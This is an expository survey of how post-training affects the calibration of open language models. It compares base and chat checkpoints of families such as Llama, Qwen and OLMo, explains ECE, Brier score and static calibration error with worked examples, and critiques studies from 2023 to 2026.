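# Calibration of base and chat checkpoints compared across open model families

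## Base and chat checkpoints and how their calibration is measured

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. In post-training, it learns to follow instructions, answer in a style people like and refuse some requests. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model. Developers who publish their models for download often release both a base checkpoint, saved at the end of pretraining, and a chat checkpoint, saved at the end of post-training. Papers also call the chat checkpoint the instruct, aligned or post-trained model. The Llama (Meta), Mistral (Mistral AI), Qwen (Alibaba), Gemma (Google), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) and Falcon (Technology Innovation Institute) families include both kinds.

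A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Anyone who wants to act on some of a model's answers and double-check the rest needs this property, since a confidence cut-off helps only if wrong answers tend to fall below it. Post-training seems to damage calibration, a concern that OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made widely known for a closed model. Outside researchers can test this on open families by running the base and chat checkpoints on the same questions. They mostly have to measure calibration themselves. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports for nine recent releases, including Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OLMo 3, and found calibration figures in none.

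### What a matched pair isolates

A matched pair is a base checkpoint and the chat checkpoint its developer made from it, both tested on the same questions. The two share an architecture and a pretraining corpus, so any difference in calibration comes from what the developer did after pretraining, usually in several steps.

The first is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines as training on prompts paired with responses. SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining. That objective rewards accurate probabilities, which gives some reason to expect a base checkpoint to be calibrated. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to favour the preferred of two responses to the same prompt, and it needs no reinforcement learning, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF),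 first trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons, then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also needs no reward model. The language model attempts tasks such as maths problems and receives a reward only when an automatic check confirms the answer.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, ran SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order on Llama 3.1 base checkpoints and released the model from each stage. Few developers do this. If only the base and final chat checkpoints are available and the chat checkpoint is worse calibrated, comparing them can't show how much of the decline came from the SFT examples, the preference data or the rewards. Outsiders also seldom know what post-training involved. Lambert and colleagues found that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on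 Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, had public post-training data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Llama 2 went through five rounds of RLHF, and modern recipes have many more stages and intermediate versions.

The bundle also differs between chat checkpoints, even when they share a base. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, turned one base model into a "Think" version that reasons at length before it answers, an "Instruct" version that answers directly, and a set of "RL-Zero" versions that skip SFT and DPO and go straight to reinforcement learning. Each version forms a matched pair with the same base, and the pairs may give different calibration results.

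A base checkpoint may also have been trained on data other than web text. After pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, the Olmo 3 team continued with 100 billion tokens of "midtraining", deliberately including instruction data and reasoning traces to prepare the model for post-training. If other developers do something similar without publishing it, their base checkpoints already reflect some of the effect of instruction data, and a comparison with the chat checkpoints misses that part. Some chat models have no released base model to compare with, such as Qwen's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, and others were trained from another chat model. Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, started from Meta's Instruct release, so comparing it with the Llama base would mix the effects of two companies' post-training.

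### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

The standard definitions for neural networks come from Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level $p$,

$$P(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers with 0.8 confidence, about 80 should be right. A model is overconfident when it is right less often than its confidence implies, and underconfident when it is right more often. The same model can be overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

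A finite set of questions is not enough to check the equation at every value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its average confidence. Points on the diagonal indicate perfect calibration, points below it overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. A large dip in the middle may come from a dozen answers out of ten thousand, so careful researchers include a histogram of confidence next to the diagram.

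Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It takes the distance between accuracy and confidence in each bin and averages these distances, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $M$ is the number of bins (usually 10) and $N$ the number of answers. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $\hat p_i$ of each answer and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

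$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower ECE and Brier scores are better. The calibration gap of a matched pair is the chat checkpoint's ECE or Brier score minus the base checkpoint's, so a positive gap means the chat checkpoint is worse.

An invented pair on 100 questions shows how the two measures behave.

| Checkpoint | Answers | Confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
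| Base, first group | 50 | 0.90 | 45 |
| Base, second group | 50 | 0.50 | 25 |
| Chat | 100 | 0.95 | 74 |

The base model is right 70 times, an accuracy of 0.70. Its accuracy equals its confidence in both groups (45 of 50 is 0.90, 25 of 50 is 0.50), so its ECE is 0. Each of the 45 right answers at 0.9 confidence adds 0.01 to the Brier total, each of the 5 wrong ones adds 0.81, and every answer at 0.5 adds 0.25 whether right or wrong. The total is 17, which divided by the 100 answers gives a Brier score of 0.17.

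The chat model is more accurate, at 0.74. All its answers sit in one bin with confidence 0.95, so its ECE is 0.95 − 0.74 = 0.21. Its four extra right answers lower this figure, because higher accuracy at the same confidence reduces the ECE of an overconfident model. Its Brier score is (74 × 0.0025 + 26 × 0.9025) / 100, or about 0.24. The calibration gap is +0.21 in ECE and about +0.07 in Brier score, although most leaderboards would rank the chat model above the base model.

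Overconfidence accounts for only part of that Brier gap. When all answers in a group share one confidence value, the Brier score exactly equals the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy, minus the spread of the groups' accuracies around the overall accuracy $a$, plus $a(1-a)$. This gives 0 − 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.17 for the base model and 0.044 − 0 + 0.192, or about 0.24, for the chat model. The middle term measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, and it is zero for the chat model because every answer gets the same confidence. Accepting only answers with confidence above 0.8 keeps 50 answers from the base model, 5 of them wrong, and all 100 from the chat model, 26 of them wrong.

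ECE has no such term. A third model that put 0.70 on all 100 answers and got 70 right would match the base model's ECE of 0, but its Brier score would be 0.21 against the base model's 0.17. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model can minimize it on average only by reporting the true probabilities. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that this limitation of ECE matters particularly for chat checkpoints. A chat checkpoint's confidence scores can collapse to values near 0 and 1 whatever the question, a pattern known as polarization. If the model's accuracy happens to be close to the collapsed value, its ECE is very low even though the scores carry almost no information about any single answer.

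AUROC measures ranking rather than calibration. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. In the example, it is 0.74 for the base model and 0.50, or chance level, for the chat model.

ECE figures from different studies are rarely directly comparable, because studies calculate ECE differently. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a study of Anthropic's models, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put an equal number of answers into each of 10 bins. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, some of which may be nearly empty. Kadavath and colleagues also computed ECE on the model's top answer only, whereas Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, counted the probabilities of all four options in each multiple-choice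 question. Counting all four also tests whether the model gives suitably low probabilities to wrong options, but it changes the scale of the scores. If the four probabilities sum to one, a model that guesses blindly and puts 0.25 on each option gets a Brier score of 0.19, whereas an even guess on a single true-or-false judgement gets 0.25. Comparing checkpoints within one study is therefore safer than comparing scores across studies.

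### Where the confidence number comes from

Both measures need a confidence for each answer, and researchers have several ways of reading one.

For multiple-choice questions, studies usually measure answer-token confidence, which is the probability the model gives the letter of its chosen option when it is about to answer. This takes one pass through the model and no judgement about wording, but the raw probability can understate the model's confidence. For example, if a model puts 0.30 on A, 0.10 on B, C and D together, and 0.60 on beginning its reply with some ordinary word, its raw confidence in A is 0.30. Rescaled so that the four letters sum to one, it is 0.75. Müller and colleagues rescale, but studies that don't will mistake the model's tendency to phrase its reply differently for doubt about the answer.

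A free-text answer has many tokens, and sequence confidence boils their probabilities down to one score. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, take the geometric mean:

$$\bar p = \exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Bigr)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $T$ the number of tokens. In *BaseCal* (2026) the score is the plain average. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the plain average is 0.67 and the geometric mean 0.55, while the probability of the whole string, the product, is only 0.16. None of these is obviously the chance that the answer is right. Averages also treat every token as equally important, an objection that Müller and colleagues record, and this can bear unevenly on a pair. A model that replies with a bare one-token name at probability 0.5 has confidence 0.5. If it wraps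 the same name in a sentence with nine other tokens at 0.99 each, the geometric mean rises to 0.92, although it is no surer of the name.

P(True) avoids the problem of length by showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is correct, and reading the probability the model assigns to "true". Kadavath and colleagues introduced it for open-ended questions, where the model proposes an answer and then judges it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues adapted it to multiple choice by asking about each of the four options, so the model's confidence in wrong answers also counts.

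Verbalized confidence is the percentage or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used both, and mapped seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", onto equal steps from 0 to 1. It is the only one of these signals that ordinary users see. But as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, it depends both on whether the model has information about its own reliability and on whether it can put that information into words. It also depends on the model following instructions, a skill that post-training teaches and a base checkpoint may lack.

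The last method samples several answers to the same question and measures agreement. If seven of ten samples give the same answer, the confidence in that answer is 0.7. Free-text answers must first be grouped, and *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups them by meaning, so that differences in wording do not lower the confidence. The method needs several generations per question instead of one, ten in this example, and a model that repeats the same mistake every time still gets a confidence of 1.0.

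A model's token probabilities may be well calibrated while its stated percentages are far off, or the other way round, so a claim that one checkpoint is better calibrated than another should specify the signal.

### Prompts and question sets

A base checkpoint continues text, so it may follow a bare question with another question. Researchers therefore often use a few-shot prompt, which places a few solved examples before the question so that the model can pick up the pattern. A prompt without examples is zero-shot. The examples affect calibration as well as accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved as they went from no examples to five. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, He, Cui and colleagues (2023) found that base models given no examples tend to be underconfident because they rarely start their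 reply with an option letter.

Chat checkpoints are instead trained on messages wrapped in a chat template, a fixed markup that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The markup differs even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* contrasts Mistral-7B-Instruct, which puts a pair of instruction markers around the user's message, with Zephyr-7B, a chat model also built on a Mistral base, which labels the speaker before each turn. Chat models perform drastically worse with the wrong markup.

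No prompt is perfectly neutral for a matched pair of base and chat checkpoints. Using the same prompt for both may handicap one of them, while using a prompt suited to each changes the prompt along with the weights. Müller and colleagues wrote four prompts with three examples each and looked for the one that led the model to put the most probability on the answer letters, which they took as a sign that it had understood the task. Huang and colleagues tested three conditions: the base checkpoint on a few-shot prompt, the chat checkpoint in its official template, and the chat checkpoint on the base checkpoint's prompt. The second and third conditions differ only in input format, and the first and third differ only in weights. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the same three-way design for multiple-choice questions.

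Three question sets recur in this work. MMLU has four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects at school, university and professional level. TriviaQA has trivia questions that call for a short free-text answer. PopQA has short factual questions about people, places and works, and includes popularity figures based on Wikipedia page views, so researchers can compare famous subjects with obscure ones. Huang and colleagues used 9,758 TriviaQA questions and 12,509 PopQA questions, and counted an answer as right if it contained one of the accepted names for the correct entity.

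## Llama and Llama 2 against Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat (2023)

Meta released the base model Llama in February 2023 and Llama 2 in July. By October, He and colleagues had compared both with chat models built from them. Meta made no chat version of the first Llama, so they used Vicuna, which university researchers had trained from Llama on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. For Llama 2 they used Meta's own Llama-2-Chat, which was trained with SFT and then RLHF. Vicuna had only SFT, so RLHF alone can't explain any calibration loss found in both families. The models ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

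### Seven tasks as multiple choice

He and colleagues put seven datasets into a common multiple-choice format, which MMLU already had. HellaSwag asks which ending fits a short scene, OpenBookQA covers elementary science, LogiQA has logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite a popular misconception. Civil Comments and IMDB are classification tasks, so they became two-option questions about whether an online comment is toxic and whether a film review is positive. Each model answered with no examples in the prompt and again with five, or as many as would fit when the film reviews were long. The option labels came in two forms, "A" and "(A)", and the choice between them matters a good deal.

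They took the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. Its confidence was the raw probability of that letter, without rescaling.

Across all tasks together, every chat model had a higher ECE than its base model, and the chat models tended to be overconfident. On some individual tasks, a chat model had the lower ECE when the prompt contained no examples. In these cases the base model was underconfident. On HellaSwag, the chat model's advantage disappeared when the prompt contained five examples.

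The appendix gives the calibration error of Llama-2-Chat 70B on each of the 57 MMLU subjects. The unweighted average is 0.17. Eleven subjects are below 0.10, mostly school-level history, politics and social science, and twelve are above 0.25, including college physics, formal logic, econometrics and professional law. These figures are slightly inflated because many subjects have only about a hundred questions, and with so few answers per bin even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error by chance. Small samples can't explain the worst cases, though, because moral scenarios (0.37) and professional law (0.31) are the two largest subjects in MMLU.

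### What five examples changed

Without examples, the base models were underconfident, since a base model may well follow "Answer:" with the text of an option or a line break instead of a letter. Five solved examples in the prompt establish that a letter comes next, and adding them tended to lower the base models' ECE. The drop was most consistent across tasks for Llama 2 70B, the largest of them.

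Adding examples to the prompt left the chat models' ECE about the same or raised it. He and colleagues repeated the test with three different sets of examples and found that this result did not depend on which set they used. The large base models had the most stable ECE. The chat models' ECE varied a lot on some tasks, but the models remained overconfident overall.

A prompt without examples therefore puts the base model at a disadvantage, while the chat model has already learned to reply with a letter. The five-example comparison is fairer, and the chat models did worse in it.

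### Answer uncertainty and format uncertainty

To account for this, He and colleagues split the probability of a reply in two. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ a possible reply and $F$ the format of that reply, for example "a bare option letter" or "a full sentence". They assume that every reply has exactly one format. Summing over all formats then leaves a single term, because the reply has zero probability under every format except its own:

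$$p(y \mid x) = p(y \mid x, F)\; p(F \mid x)$$

The raw probability of an option letter is the product of two factors, answer uncertainty and format uncertainty. Answer uncertainty is the probability of that letter given that the model replies with a letter. Format uncertainty is the total probability of all replies in the given format, which for option letters is the sum over A, B, C and D. Only answer uncertainty bears on whether the model knows the answer.

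As an invented example, say a base model and a chat model each answer 80% of a set of questions correctly and have the same probabilities on every question.

| Model and prompt | Format | Answer | Confidence (product) | Distance from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Base, five examples | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Chat, no examples | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
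| Chat, five examples | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The base model's answer uncertainty is correct with or without examples, and the examples only fix the format. The chat model's answer probability is too high in both cases. Without examples, leftover uncertainty about the format happens to lower its confidence to about the right level, so it looks well calibrated. Five examples remove that uncertainty and expose the error. The invented chat model behaves much as the real ones did on HellaSwag.

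The two ways of writing the options let researchers estimate the format and answer factors separately. With labels like "A", the letter directly follows "Answer:", so its probability combines both kinds of uncertainty. With "(A)", a reply in the expected format has to begin with a bracket. The probability of the bracket after "Answer:" estimates the format factor, and the probability of each letter after the bracket estimates the answer factor. The zero-example prompts printed in the appendix end with the open bracket, so the model has little left to predict except the letter.

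When given the chat template and no examples, the chat models were underconfident with "A" and overconfident with "(A)". The same logic explains the difference. Uncertainty about the format lowered the probability of "A", while the bracket in "(A)" settled the format and left only the inflated answer probability. With five examples, accuracy and ECE were about the same with the template as without it.

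### Is the base model's answer uncertainty calibrated?

The account works only if a base model's answer uncertainty is calibrated. The pretraining objective gives some reason to expect this, and Kadavath et al. had already found large pretrained models well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. He et al. then observed low ECE in the Llama base models once examples had established the answer format, though this held less well for smaller models than for the 70B model. They conceded that some pretrained models may not be well calibrated across tasks.

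One objection is that five solved examples might correct the model's beliefs about the answers as well as fix the format, in which case the zero-example answer uncertainty was never calibrated. A fine-tuning experiment by He et al. bears on this. They trained three versions of Llama 13B on Quora question pairs, where the task is to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and then tested them on MMLU. For the first version, the training loss counted only the opening bracket, so the model learned how to reply but got no direct signal about which letter to choose. The loss counted only the letter for the second version, and both the bracket and the letter for the third.

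The bracket-only model, which was taught only the format, had about the same accuracy, ECE and confidence without examples as the original base model had with five. This suggests that the base model had mostly been learning the format from the examples. The two versions trained on the letters became overconfident on MMLU, much like a typical chat model.

This is good but limited evidence for the split. The training set was a single yes-or-no task, and the experiment used LoRA to avoid overfitting it, training a small number of added weights while leaving the original ones fixed. Training on either the bracket or the letters also shifted the other's probabilities, so the two tokens measure format and answer uncertainty only roughly. Nobody knew how to separate format from answer in a free-text reply, which has no bracket, and He et al. called the schemes proofs of concept for that reason.

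### How post-training inflates the answer probability

They attribute the inflation to both stages of post-training. In SFT, the loss pushes the model towards assigning probability 1 to both the format and the content of the approved response. The developer wants that certainty about format, but the model also learns to be certain about content, which its knowledge may not support.

Preference training can also make a model overconfident. The reward model's loss keeps falling as it widens the difference between the scores of the preferred and the rejected response. The language model is then trained to maximize the reward, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best solution multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the result, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If a model starts at 0.7 on one answer and 0.3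 on the other, and the rewards differ by 2 in favor of the first with $\beta = 1$, it ends at about 0.95 and 0.05. If answers like the first one are right 70% of the time on new questions, the added 0.25 is overconfidence. Pairs of responses that differ only in style would not have this effect on the answers, but real preference data mix style with correctness.

He et al. attributed the overconfidence to a conflation of the two uncertainties in their preprint abstract, but directly to the altered answer uncertainty in their ICLR abstract. The second explanation fits the bracket experiment better, since training on the letters alone was enough to cause the overconfidence.

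If post-training mainly sharpens the answer probabilities, flattening them again should improve calibration. Temperature scaling does this by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant $T$ before they become probabilities, which leaves the ranking of the options, and hence the accuracy, unchanged. With two options, $T = 2.5$ turns 0.95 into 0.76. He and colleagues tried several ways to choose $T$ for Llama-2-Chat 70B. Fitting it to five labelled questions per MMLU subject reduced the average ECE over subjects from 0.17 to 0.15. Using 2.5 for all subjects, as Kadavath and colleagues had proposed, reduced it to 0.11. The best method reduced it to 0.10 by choosing, for each subject, the $T$ that moved the chat model's letter probabilities closest to the base model's.

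| MMLU subject | Llama-2-Chat 70B as released | After matching to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Virology | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| Econometrics | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Professional law | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| High school biology | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Sociology | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| High school psychology | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| High school government and politics | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Matching reduced the error in 49 of the 57 subjects. It fits only one number per subject to the base model's probabilities, yet it removes a good part of the error, which is decent evidence that the base model still gives the better estimate of the odds. In most of the other eight subjects, including high school biology, the worst case, the chat model had little error to remove, and the correction overshot or added noise.

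### Zhu and colleagues on the stages of training

In November 2023, Zhu, Xu and colleagues published *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, for which they post-trained Llama 7B themselves instead of testing finished chat models. They therefore knew the training data and could test the model after each epoch (one pass through the training set). This gives a much cleaner comparison than Llama-2-Chat does, but it covers only one small base model and small-scale post-training.

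They scored models on three tasks. For ordinary text, they cut passages from the Pile, a large public training corpus, at a random point and checked whether the model's next token matched the original. For facts, they used Wikipedia passages and checked the first token of a named person, place or thing. The last task was MMLU with five examples in the prompt. They drew 100,000 samples for each of the first two tasks and computed ECE over ten equal-width bins.

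They studied pretraining on Pythia, eight models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. On ordinary text, every size had an ECE below 0.1. On MMLU, all eight were barely better than guessing, yet ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models gave lower and more tightly grouped confidence on questions they could not answer correctly. Calibration also improved over pretraining on most measures, although on MMLU the last checkpoint tested was worse than the one before. He and colleagues saw the same broad trend with size in the Llama base models, where the largest was the best calibrated. In both studies, then, good calibration in base models depends partly on size.

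For instruction tuning, Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 7B on one of two datasets, sampled down to the same size. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks. OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers, of which they used 11,000 English exchanges. Ordinary fine-tuning on Alpaca damaged calibration the most, and the damage grew with each of the three epochs. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less damage. When they mapped the responses by meaning, Alpaca's fell into dense clusters and OpenAssistant's spread out. They suggested, as an intuition, that Alpaca's lack of variety caused the greater damage, but a comparison of two datasets can't separate variety from the other differences between machine-written and human-written text.

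Training with LoRA hurt calibration far less than ordinary fine-tuning did on all three tasks. ECE often changed by only about 0.001 between epochs. Accuracy stayed roughly stable across these settings, so most of the rise in ECE must come from higher confidence rather than worse answers.

The OpenAssistant model was an early exception to the decline. On MMLU, it was better calibrated than the original Llama after its first epoch, but later epochs undid the gain. The Alpaca model trained with LoRA also improved at first. Zhu and colleagues suggested that learning to follow instructions may explain the OpenAssistant gain. In He and colleagues' terms, that would be a gain from learning the format, before the answer probabilities became inflated. This explanation fits imperfectly, because the five examples in the prompt should already have taught the model most of the format.

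Both teams found that training on example responses is enough to make a Llama model overconfident, even though Vicuna and the Alpaca-tuned model were trained on different data. The teams disagree about reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues continued training the Alpaca-tuned model with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, using a reward model trained on responses that GPT-4 had ranked. Three epochs of this caused no significant further rise in ECE, so they concluded that RLHF might do no further harm to the calibration of an already instruction-tuned model.

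There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. They ran the PPO stage with LoRA, which had barely changed calibration during instruction tuning, so the null result may be due to LoRA as much as to PPO. The starting model was also already overconfident, which left less room for calibration to get worse. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, later found that preference alignment itself harms calibration, as the reward argument above implies.

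### Which findings later families repeated

Later studies also found higher calibration error in chat models than in their base models. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) found this in Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Qwen when they read confidence from the option letters, although other ways of reading confidence sometimes reversed the result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same increase in all six of their Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 pairs, at both small and large sizes. In *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026), the ECE of Qwen3-8B on MMLU is 0.061 for the base model and 0.136 for the chat model, with accuracy nearly the same at about 83%. The pattern also appears in free-text answers, which He and colleagues' method could not handle. On short factual questions, Huang and colleagues measured a calibration error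 of 0.018 for the Llama 3.1 8B base model and 0.262 for its chat version.

The severe underconfidence of base models prompted without examples seems more specific to 2023. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put no examples in their prompts, and their base models had an ECE of only 0.04 to 0.10. They scored all four options of each question, which dilutes the error on the top answer, but dilution doesn't fully explain the low ECE, because the invented base model above, with 0.30 of its probability on the letters, would still get about 0.18 on that measure. Newer base checkpoints may have been trained on enough question-and-answer text to predict a letter after "Answer:". The low ECE could also come from the scoring, if the four letter probabilities were rescaled to sum to one, since that removes the format factor entirely.

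## Pairs compared under several measures of confidence and error

He and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of an option letter and scored it with ECE, which uses only the chosen option. Other measures of confidence or error might have led to a different conclusion about the chat models. In September 2024, Oh and Hwang tested this on seven matched pairs: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B and Qwen2 72B. They also used HellaSwag and MMLU, and added ARC-Easy (school science), MedMCQA (medicine) and PIQA (everyday physical common sense). They reported MMLU's humanities and STEM subjects separately, for six tasks in total, and included no solved examples in the prompts.

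### Three ways to read confidence

The continuation-sum method appends each option to the question separately and adds up the model's scores for the option's tokens. Continuation-min keeps only the lowest of those scores. The choice method lists the options in the prompt under capital letters and uses the score of each letter, as He and colleagues did.

Oh and Hwang introduced the minimum because answer options often overlap, and they wanted a score that would bring out the differences. One MMLU question, for example, offers four masses in kilograms that are all 2.2 times a power of ten and differ only in the exponent. Oh and Hwang don't describe how they turned the scores into probabilities, but the usual step is to exponentiate them and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

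With that step, the shared opening doesn't affect the sum, because it has the same probability in all four options and cancels out, but it can distort the minimum. Suppose everything before the exponent is one token, and a model gives the exponents 11, 14, 16 and 20 probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.2.

| Method | 11 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, whatever the probability of the opening | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
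| Minimum, opening has probability 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Minimum, opening has probability 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the opening is the least likely token in every option, the minimum is the same for all four and doesn't reflect the model's preference for 14. It is unclear how often this happens with real questions, but it is a reason to give less weight to results that appear only under the minimum. Every extra token normally lowers the sum, so a long option can lose to a short one just because it is longer.

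### Static calibration error

Oh and Hwang also used two measures of error. One was ECE. The other was static calibration error (SCE), which Nixon and colleagues had proposed in 2019 and which scores the probability of every option:

$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_{mk}|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_{mk}) - \mathrm{conf}(B_{mk})\bigr|$$

Here $K$ is the number of options and $N$ is the number of questions. The set $B_{mk}$ contains the questions for which the probability of option $k$ falls in bin $m$. $\mathrm{conf}(B_{mk})$ is the average of those probabilities, and $\mathrm{acc}(B_{mk})$ is the share of those questions for which $k$ is the right answer.

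ECE and SCE can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, A is the right answer to 70 of 100 questions, and B, C and D are each the right answer to ten. Each model gives the same four probabilities on every question.

| Checkpoint | A | B | C | D | ECE | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| Chat | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.09 |

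Both models always choose A. The chat model's confidence in A equals its accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its SCE is twice the base model's because it puts far too much probability on B and too little on C and D.

### Where the error fell after tuning

Under the sum method, ECE was lower in the chat checkpoint than in the base checkpoint for OLMo 7B and the 72B Qwen model on HellaSwag, and for Llama 3 8B on the MMLU humanities subjects. In these cases, SCE rose or barely changed. Oh and Hwang found that SCE rose consistently under the sum method, and they used it alone for the rest of the study.

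He et al. attributed a similar reversal on HellaSwag to the base model's uncertainty about the answer format. This can't fully explain the reversal here, because the sum method doesn't use answer letters.

Under the minimum method, SCE fell in four cases. On HellaSwag and PIQA respectively, it fell by 1.25% and 2.67% for Llama 3 8B, and by 6.08% and 6.28% for Mistral 7B. These percentages are relative to the base model's error, so the largest fall would take an error of 0.100 to about 0.094. Oh and Hwang give no error bars, and differences this small could easily be noise, so "no change" is a safer description of these four cases than "improvement". Mistral is also the exception in later work on scientific questions.

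When confidence was measured from option letters, SCE rose for all seven pairs on all six tasks, which is all 42 comparisons. The comparisons aren't independent, since each task uses the same pairs, but such a uniform result is hard to attribute to chance.

### The ranking of families

Oh and Hwang then ranked the pairs by how much SCE rose with option letters. Rank 1 is the largest relative rise.

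| Pair | ARC-Easy, PIQA and both parts of MMLU | HellaSwag | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Gemma 7B | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The order hardly changes from task to task. Oh and Hwang argue that the seven models have no large structural differences, so the order must come mainly from the data and algorithms each developer used in post-training.

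That is plausible, but the ranking can't establish it, because a relative rise depends on the starting point. A pair whose error goes from 0.02 to 0.06 ranks above one that goes from 0.10 to 0.20, although the second pair has the larger calibration gap. A family with a very well calibrated base model could therefore top the list after a fairly small increase in error. Model size is also a confounder. Both of the 70B-class models rank in the lower half, and in Llama 3, the only family with two sizes, the 8B pair had the larger rise on five of the six tasks. For these reasons, the table is not a reliable ranking of post-training recipes.

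### Is option letters plus SCE "stricter"?

Oh and Hwang conclude that chat tuning consistently harms calibration "under stricter analysis conditions", meaning with confidence measured on option letters and error measured by SCE. They consider these conditions stricter because letters remove the overlap between options and SCE takes the confidence of all options into account.

Strict would normally mean that a model which passes the strict test also passes the lenient one. SCE doesn't have this relation to ECE. The invented chat model above passes on ECE and fails on SCE, but a model can also do the reverse. Take 200 questions of two kinds, 100 of each:

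| Kind of question | Probabilities on A, B, C, D | How often each is right |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Other | 0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 |

The model gives A a probability of 0.4 on all 200 questions, and A is correct on 80 of them, or 40%. The probabilities for the other three options also match how often each is correct, so SCE is 0. But on the questions where the model chooses A, its confidence is 0.4 and it is correct only 30% of the time. ECE is 0.05. SCE is more complete because it uses all the probabilities, but it can miss miscalibration in the chosen answer, which is the one a user acts on.

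The letter method is a different test from the continuation methods more than a stricter one. With letters, the prompt lists all four options and the model compares them. The continuation methods score each option's text as a likely next piece of writing, so factors such as length and phrasing affect the result. The letter method is therefore cleaner, and it matches how people usually put multiple-choice questions to chat models. If anything, using letters without examples in the prompt should have favoured the chat models, but the chat models still did worse in all 42 cases.

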